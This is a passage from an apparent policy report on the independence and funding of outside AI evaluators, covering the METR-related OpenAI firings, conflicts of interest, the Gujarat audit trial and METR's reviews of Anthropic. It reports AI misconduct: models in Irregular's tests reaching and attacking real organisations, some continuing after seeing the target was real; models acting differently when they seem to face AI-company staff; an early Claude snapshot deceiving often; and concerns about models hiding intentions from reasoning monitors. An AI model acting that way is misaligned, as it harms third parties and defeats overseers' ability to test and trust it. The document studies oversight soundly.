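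Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

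Balesni gave a similar account of his exit call. He wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

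OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. In a public statement, it said it had also found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their published letter. It denied that raising safety concerns had played any part and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

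The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. METR declined to comment to NPR.

The public record doesn't show whether any of the three shared information with METR or anyone else without permission, what the wider breach of trust was, or whether OpenAI explained it to them. No court or independent investigator is known to have examined the evidence, and nothing published by early December appears to have settled the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may apply a genuine rule strictly to employees it finds troublesome and overlook the same offence by others. To tell whether this happened here, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

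Mowshowitz says that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of the company's history. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. That history is a reason for suspicion, but it can't show what Balesni, Korbak or Wang did. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little.

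The firings could discourage other employees whichever account is right. Engineers who believe Korbak will be careful about what they say to METR, and even those who accept OpenAI's account don't know what the three did wrong, so they can't be sure of avoiding it. Wang wrote that the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with such groups. Both claims are hard to check because outsiders can't see when an employee decides not to mention something.

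In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in November it announced a new agreement with METR, narrower than the one METR had proposed.

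The three also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November terms partly do this by listing approved contacts and requiring Apollo Research's assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI says it also has a process for assessors to get company statements about things they learn informally. Employees who read these terms will know what is allowed. But they will also know that the company will hear of any serious doubt about a manager they take to the assessors, and after October that may be enough to keep them quiet.

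### How to tell whether the clauses matter

Developers say they redact reports to protect secrets, but critics suspect they also remove embarrassing findings. Someone with access to both the full and published versions of a report could check whether they do. One group of specialists could also read the full version under a confidentiality agreement while another read the public one, and both could then estimate the risk. If their estimates were similar, the redactions would have done little to limit readers' ability to judge the risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings and could make the comparison itself, but outsiders would have more reason to believe someone from outside OpenAI.

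Developers could also agree to release redacted passages after, say, two years, unless an independent reviewer found them still dangerous. Many training secrets will be worth much less by then, because competitors will have caught up. If the passages turned out to be mostly about training methods and computing power, developers could cite that record the next time they asked for redactions. The prospect of release might also make them more careful about what they remove.

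Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence should also be published because people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on a developer's alignment tests has learned to game them. A patient can accept a doctor's "all clear" without seeing the scan because medicine has well-tested ways of reading scans. AI evaluators are still working out how to interpret their results, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find out which methods work.

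Apollo Research's two reports will provide a first test of the attestation rule if they include how many statements Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm and how many OpenAI declined to confirm. Many refusals would support the critics, but a small number would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that OpenAI was cooperative or that its employees had told the assessors very little.

An independent lawyer could read OpenAI's investigation file on the dismissals and report whether the evidence supported them and whether the company had treated similar cases the same way. OpenAI cites privacy as its reason for saying little, but Balesni, Korbak and Wang could consent to the review. Balesni has already invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns to them in writing.

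## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator with deep access and the right to publish may still go easy on a company that decides whether to hire it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who writes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Evaluators disagree about how to deal with this. METR refuses developers' money, while Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay.

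### How the incentive works

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year and renews the contract four times out of five. On average, the evaluator can expect four more years of work, worth $8 million. If a harsh report halves the chance of the next renewal, it can expect only two more years, so publishing the report costs it an average of $4 million, even if the developer never threatens it. The developer can also choose among evaluators, which helps those with a reputation for leniency.

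Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays an evaluator can affect its findings. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

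An evaluator that refuses payment still needs access from the developer, and it may accept other limits too. METR took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face attack, but fear of discouraging future invitations still influenced its report. METR also assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay in September 2026, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, Tom's Guide reported.

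Careers create a third incentive. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff. An evaluator's employees may therefore hope to work for the company they are examining. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that evaluators who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it that they can't yet sell.

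A developer can also buy a stake in an entire evaluation company. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI mainly sold training data to model developers. Four months later Meta bought nearly half of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

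A developer that chooses its evaluator can get a lenient report even if everyone is honest. Competent evaluators differ in what they look for and how much evidence they want before they call something dangerous. A developer can pick one whose views suit it, or one that specialises in a risk the developer already handles well. Having someone else pay would not fix this if the developer still chose the evaluator.

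### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that better incentives make auditors more honest comes from a two-year trial that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's dirtier plants had needed a yearly audit, for which an auditor visited three times and measured pollutants in the air and water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

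Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Despite these seemingly strict rules, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000.

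The trial covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to hire private auditors. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
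- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat tests earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old system. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% of the repeat readings were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good.

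Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, a drop of about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cut pollution the most.

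In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The new system therefore didn't work merely by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed, though they have weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Some false reporting continued, and roughly three in ten plants under each system submitted no audit, so changing who paid didn't stop plants from evading the requirement.

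### What AI could copy from Gujarat

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A fund could pay every evaluator a fee set in advance, which no developer could raise or withhold. The fee would have to cover the cost of the work, because an evaluator that loses money on every hour has a reason to look less closely.

Random assignment would be harder with AI evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and they all measured the same things. The few dozen AI evaluators worldwide specialise, so a biology group like SecureBio can't stand in for Apollo Research on scheming. If only two or three organisations can do a job, choosing between them at random adds little, but it would still help if someone other than the developer chose.

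AI evaluators could repeat tests more exactly than the engineers in Gujarat could. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, but a developer can save a version of a model, and a second team can rerun the first team's tests on it. However, the Gujarat engineers used standard methods to check readings against a numerical limit. Evaluators have no standard way to measure scheming, and if two of them disagree about whether a safety argument is sound, a third opinion may not settle who was right.

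Paying AI evaluators for accuracy could backfire if their pay depended on matching a second evaluator, because they would have a reason to guess what the other would say. A fund could instead plant flaws in a model or a set of records, so that it knew the right answers, and pay evaluators for finding them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, in which a monitor's employer changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it.

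An evaluation fund couldn't copy the legal force of Gujarat's audit scheme. Plants there had to accept the auditors they were assigned, and the regulator acted on bad results. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits. An honest report on an AI developer would probably change less if no authority was ready to act on it.

### How AI evaluators are funded now

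METR is funded mainly by donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic funding initiative. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026. METR may not have received all of that money yet, but with fewer than 50 full-time employees, it can afford to turn down a developer's fee.

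METR still accepts free use of developers' models. It says it uses "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. The $400,000 worth of computing in the Hugging Face investigation gives an idea of the scale. If a developer withdrew its tokens, METR would have to pay for them or do less work. METR could publish the yearly value of what each company gives it, so readers could judge how much it depends on each one.

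In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay "fair market value", because it wants evaluation to develop into an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and won't take other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular answer, but they don't remove the incentive to win the next contract. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, the same legal form that OpenAI and Anthropic have.

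Some organisations get money from several kinds of funders. Epoch AI's *Support us* says the research group gets most of its money from grants and donations, but also some from large AI companies, such as Google, and from government agencies. This makes it less dependent on any one funder, though readers would need to know each funder's share to tell how much less.

Vals AI is a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work. CNBC reported that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and had announced a $40 million funding round in August. That funding lets it refuse a bad contract today, but its investors expect growth, and AI developers would be natural customers.

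Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly. It cited the work's "importance and urgency" and said there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years to expand such work, so Accenture is also investing its own money.

Accenture has more than that contract at stake. Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group in December 2025, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. Accenture helps other businesses adopt Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe could cost it sales even if Anthropic took the criticism well. In their open letter, the evaluators asked for assessors without such ties. But a large consultancy can survive losing one client more easily than a small firm can, and ITPro reports that Accenture's deal lets it evaluate other developers too.

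Goodfire has a different conflict of interest at OpenAI, because it will both advise the company's researchers and publish findings about their models. If OpenAI changes its training on Goodfire's advice, Goodfire will later judge a model it helped shape, and an unfavourable finding could mean that its own advice was poor. This conflict would exist even if OpenAI paid Goodfire nothing. The public record to early December doesn't show what, if anything, OpenAI pays. OpenAI could avoid the problem by having somebody else assess any model that Goodfire helped improve.

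### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Donors can have conflicts of interest as well. David Sacks criticized METR over its ties to Anthropic's investors, and METR's donor list partly supports that criticism. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a 2025 grant of $120,000 plus $428,000 in matching money, made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and names Jaan Tallinn as its source. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

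METR's *Why donate?* says METR can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. That rule doesn't mention investors, who may have a larger financial stake in a company than most of its employees do.

None of this is evidence that a donor has influenced a METR report. The Tallinn grant equals about 4% of what METR raised in 2024, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety case. A donor with shares in Anthropic might want METR to be gentle with Anthropic or harsh with OpenAI, but some people who invest in AI companies also worry about AI, so it is unclear which way such a donor would push. But METR lists donors without the amount each gave, so outsiders can't work out how much it depends on people with such stakes. METR could publish the amounts and ask large donors to declare any shares in companies it evaluates.

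### Five remedies

Anthropic says that in the long term the money to pay evaluators should come from "pooled or government sources". The table compares these sources with three other remedies.

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who could still put pressure on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | An independent fund | Developers together | Developers acting together |
| Random assignment | A lottery among qualified evaluators | A central fund, as in Gujarat | Developers who might hire the evaluator's staff |
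| Philanthropy | Usually still the developer | Donors | Donors, and developers through access |
| State payment | A public body | Taxpayers | The government in office |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy under which each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for a top company, about what large listed companies pay their accountants. A nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period, so a developer could no longer punish a critical assessor by cancelling its contract. Assessors could also report interference through a protected channel.

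But the developers would still pay for the fund together, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could start it. The developers share an interest in easy tests, and if the fund hired assessors who embarrassed all of them, they could all stop paying. A law could make the levy compulsory, which would answer most of this objection. Legislators would also need to base the levy on something other than capital spending alone, because some developers rent much of their computing power.

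**Random assignment.** A lottery would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. It is the only one of these remedies that has been tested in a field experiment, though Duflo and colleagues tested it only together with other changes. The strongest objection is that randomly chosen evaluators may be bad ones. Someone who already knows a developer's systems may quickly find problems that a newcomer would miss. A fund could reduce this disadvantage by assigning evaluators for two or three years at a time, but it would then have to wait longer to replace a poor one.

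**Philanthropy.** Donations already pay for METR's work and let it investigate questions that no client would fund. But donors decide which risks get attention, nobody can vote them out, and they can lose interest. METR's recent fundraising suggests that money isn't the immediate problem for METR, the best-known evaluator, but it is little evidence of how less famous ones will fare.

**State payment.** Governments already fund some of this work. UK AISI supports METR, which also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on risks of losing control of AI. Public money would free evaluators from depending on customers and donors. But it would expose them to the same political pressure as licensed auditors, since a government can cut an evaluator's budget without giving the real reason. A budget fixed for several years, with an independent board choosing the evaluators, would limit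 that pressure. Scale AI argued in 2025 that governments could not build enough testing capacity to meet demand without outside companies. It had an obvious interest in making that claim, and even if it is right, governments could still pay private evaluators.

LawAI prefers to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that trusted a lenient evaluator would charge too little and might then have to pay for the damage with its own money, so it would want an accurate report. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) says insurers could charge less to developers that met safety standards, as car insurers offer discounts for safe driving, and that compulsory cover would guarantee victims minimum compensation.

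Insurers might even take more care than developers do. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets only part of the benefit, because the neighbours' houses become safer too, while a company that insures the whole street gets much more of it. An insurer that covered several AI developers could similarly gain from paying for better tests that all of them could use.

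The strongest objection is that insurers may not be able to judge the risk either. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurers of companies that use AI can't tell whether their customers have the safeguards they claim. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never found a good way to verify customers' security. A legal duty to buy insurance also would not make insurers willing to sell it. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

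Insurance also has a problem with very large disasters, because no insurer could pay for all the damage. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected bill is only $10 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that to prevent the disaster. Insurance could still work well for smaller, more frequent harms. For the worst risks, the state would have to set the safety requirements itself or share the cost with insurers. Either way, it would need evaluators to advise it.

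A compulsory levy, with an independent fund choosing the evaluators, looks like the best of these remedies for now. It resembles the system in Gujarat and doesn't depend on insurers being able to price a catastrophe. It would need a law, and until there is one, donations are better than direct payment by the developer.

### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could run a version of the Gujarat trial on AI evaluators. They would plant known flaws in models or safety records, then randomly assign each assessment to an evaluator chosen and paid by either the developer or a fund. Both groups of evaluators would need the same access and time. If they reported the flaws equally often, critics would have less reason to object to direct payment by developers.

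The trial would need roughly 40 assessments in each group to detect an effect as large as Gujarat's, where false reports of compliance fell from about 29% to about 5%. That is a lot for a field this small, but an assessment could be a single narrow task, such as checking whether a monitor covers every use of a model. Evaluators who knew they were in a trial might behave better, so the researchers would have to mix the planted flaws into ordinary work.

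As a cheaper first comparison, Anthropic could give Accenture and METR the same chapter of its next risk report, with the same supporting documents, and let each publish its review before seeing the other's. If Accenture found as many serious weaknesses as METR, that would be some evidence that its commercial ties weren't affecting its judgement. If it found fewer, Anthropic would need to repeat the exercise with an unpaid team whose skill was similar to Accenture's, because Accenture might have less experience reviewing safety arguments.

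## Who checks the evaluators, and whether their findings change decisions

Even an evaluator that no developer had chosen or paid could make mistakes, and developers could ignore its correct findings. In 2026 a mistake by one evaluation firm let AI models break into real organisations' computer systems. The field had no professional body that could investigate or punish the firm, so the public learned what had happened mainly from the firm and its clients.

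### The Irregular tests

The firm was Irregular, which has about 45 employees and tests how well models can hack. In a typical test, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular tells a model to carry out a cyberattack and do whatever the goal requires. It also tells the model that the environment is safe. The environment often has no internet connection, but in some of the 2026 tests a settings error gave it one, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real systems outside.

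Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found that six had compromised three real organisations, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). The organisations had never agreed to take part. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that two of them noticed nothing until someone told them.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted that the firm was at fault. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he blamed time pressure and a misunderstanding that left the isolation controls wrongly set, and said the models had not subverted any safeguards. He had earlier told The Indian Express that the models made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Anthropic also described a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that neither company had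 checked the other's assumptions.

The developers share some of the responsibility. In four of Anthropic's six runs, the model, which Anthropic had trained, came across evidence that its target was real and carried on anyway. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models when outsiders evaluate them. It seems fair to hold Irregular responsible for the open connection, and each developer for what its model did next and for how long that went unnoticed. The legal position is less clear. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that questions about liability and disclosure were still open in August.

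Irregular was slow to tell the public how far the problem went. On 7 August it declined to tell Martin whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. But according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), it had told all four developers in late July, so it apparently knew by then that Google was affected too. Google disclosed its case last. Irregular's contracts may have required it to stay silent, but its silence let each client decide when the public would hear about the evaluator's mistake.

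Irregular says it fixed the setting the same day and has since worked on documenting its setups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments. SC Media's commentary argues that contracts should go further and let clients ask, months later, whether their past tests ran on a faulty setup. The evaluator could answer only if it had recorded the exact configuration of every run.

### Measurements that mean less than they seem to

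Irregular's error was easy to fix once somebody found it, but a test that runs as planned and shows less than people think is harder to correct.

METR's best-known measurement is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for some recent models by up to 20%. In May it said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. METR deserves credit for publishing all this itself. But people had been quoting the earlier figures for months, and a developer or legislator who used them to judge how fast AI was improving may never have seen the correction.

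Models may also behave differently for evaluators. Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they seemed to be talking to. Their behaviour differed little on average, but they answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so a tester can't easily tell when a model has recognised someone. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

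Evaluators also have to work too fast. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but got only four. It narrowed its assessment to fit and told readers how little time it had. AEF-1, the disclosure standard it follows, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, NPR reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Developers set these deadlines, but an evaluator that accepts one still lends its name to a rushed test.

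Few evaluators have all the skills an audit needs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors can't audit a development role that has no counterpart on their team. In May 2026, METR considered Anthropic's argument that if its model couldn't automate AI research, it probably couldn't automate other dangerous research either. METR thought this was likely but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

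Evaluations still have some value despite these doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who has stressed how poorly test results generalise, also told NPR that researchers now have fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Evaluators can answer some questions much better than others, so they need to report how sure they are of each answer.

### Standards for evaluation reports

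Public bodies have started to set out what a good report contains. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, asks evaluators to state:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to;
- the method;
- the exact model and settings;
- the uncertainty in the results;
- any conflict of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

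The guidance illustrates why uncertainty matters with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its true score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. The guidance also lists what evaluators should withhold, such as questions about making weapons, working attack methods, and enough of the test questions that developers can't train a model on all of them.

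Canada belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments' AI institutes that also includes those of Britain, the United States and the EU. The network's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is more technical. For example, it advises evaluators who use one AI model to grade another's answers to compare a sample of the grades with human judgements. But the guide covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It therefore doesn't cover most of the work that Irregular, Apollo Research and METR do for developers.

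Evaluators still fall well short of such advice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the model's settings. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, outsiders gave 16.6% of these details, too few to make most of their work repeatable, and developers gave none.

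In the same data, 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test had a score from only one party, so a second party had rarely checked the result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Some of these differences probably come from legitimate choices about settings, but readers can't tell which ones if the reports omit the settings.

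### No licence, liability or discipline

Evaluators don't have to follow this guidance. Anyone can call themselves an AI evaluator, and California's register of auditors won't change that before 2029. It is also unclear whether an evaluator that wrongly clears a model owes anything to the people the model later harms.

The most serious gap is that no independent body can suspend an evaluator for careless work. A developer can drop an evaluator whose work it dislikes, so the organisations best able to punish an evaluator are the ones it examines.

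Peer review could make up for some of this, but secrecy limits it. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, at first only a small METR team could see the draft. METR also needed Anthropic's permission to ask Apollo Research what it had seen when it tested an early version of the same model.

METR's reviews include appendices on how METR carried them out, which another evaluator could use to judge whether METR asked the right questions. But that evaluator would be volunteering, and METR would have no obligation to respond.

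### Friends and former colleagues

Critics also say evaluators are too close to the people they judge. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects embedded auditors to get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends.

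Some of these ties predate the embedded teams, and METR has said they extended to people directly involved in one of its evaluations. It also said that free computing and access to unreleased models gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

Evaluators reply that ties to developers are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths with the people they assess. METR says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias.

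Bloomfield's point explains why evaluators and developers have worked together in the past, but it doesn't justify letting people review the work of close friends. METR could have someone without such ties, or a university group, sign off on the conclusions. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is evidence against capture, but it isn't conclusive, because reviewers who have absorbed a company's way of thinking can still find fault with its arguments. The harm may be that they don't think to ask other questions.

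### What METR's reviews changed at Anthropic

Even a competent, independent evaluator makes little difference if the developer ignores its findings. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best record of how a developer responds to such findings, because METR published its disagreements and, in some cases, what Anthropic did about them.

| Review | METR's view of the risk | Main disagreement | What followed |
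|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | The model might hide bad intentions without writing them down | Anthropic revised the report before publication |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic's tests might miss misbehaviour if the model knew it was being tested | Anthropic sent METR a revised report |
| May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | Very low, but the report didn't show it | A staff survey was weak evidence | METR expected Anthropic to correct two statements |
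| November 2026, automated research | Low as of mid-July | Anthropic's models might have crossed its early-warning threshold | Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis |

METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report had the clearest effect. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for its future safety obligations (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look good. Such training could teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that it had done a negligible amount of this training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot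 Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

Anthropic made the discovery while answering METR's question, which is good evidence that METR caused the change. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. These totals only roughly measure METR's influence, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had dealt with others that METR raised in conversation.

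In May 2026 METR found a mistake in how Anthropic had reported a survey that was its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of them did not at first choose the lowest answer, so Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

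A larger problem was that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have been unanimous. METR also objected that Anthropic had introduced the survey as a way to rule out the danger, which could have nudged people towards reassuring answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%, surveying more people and using neutral wording.

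METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. The public had also been using the model for months without credible reports that it was automating dangerous research. METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's original report alone. Likewise, METR (2026) wrote in March that it would have been less confident about sabotage if the model had not already been on sale for weeks without a major incident.

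An evaluator reviewing a model before its release can't use that kind of evidence. If METR had received the automated-research report before Claude Opus 4.6 went on sale, it might have had to tell Anthropic that the company's case for low risk had failed. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would then have delayed the model. METR finished its reviews after the models were already in use, so the reviews could change what Anthropic wrote and what it did next, but not its decision to release them.

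### Whether an outsider has stopped a release

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of the model and advised against deploying it, either internally or externally, because it deceived people so often. Anthropic released a later version, which it said had the underlying problem to a lesser degree, and disclosed Apollo's advice in the accompanying system card.

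Anthropic did not sell the snapshot that Apollo Research had warned about, but the warning may not have been the reason. Developers keep training a model after early tests, so Anthropic would probably have replaced the snapshot anyway. The advice may have made Anthropic work harder on the problem or delay the release, but the system card doesn't show whether it did either. METR later talked to Apollo Research about its tests and asked Anthropic for evidence about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots and how the company had dealt with it. METR then agreed that the risk of sabotage from the released model was low.

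It is just as easy to give an evaluator too much credit. METR studied Anthropic's pace of development from mid-August to late October 2026. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown came out during that period, on 12 September, but METR did not publish its findings until November, so the published findings could not have prompted the essay. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also said the work was separate from the company's pledge on embedded evaluators. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about parts of the analysis, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

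None of these cases shows an outside evaluator stopping a release on its own. There may be unreported cases that do, because a developer that delays a model after a private warning has little reason to announce it. METR's reviews found the risk low each time, so they gave Anthropic no strong reason to stop. A better test of an evaluator's influence would be a case in which the evaluator called a model too dangerous before its release and the developer disagreed.

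Developers do act on findings when the fixes are inexpensive. Anthropic corrected its report, OpenAI says it fixed weaknesses after the July to August exercise, and IBM and Microsoft improved their products after Gender Shades. Delaying a major model could cost a company far more than any of these fixes, so a record of making them is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a finding that warranted a delay.

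Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could make more use of outside evaluators. It can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it had not requested one of the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. An evaluator commissioned by the Trust would report to people with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board.

### How to score evaluators and trace decisions

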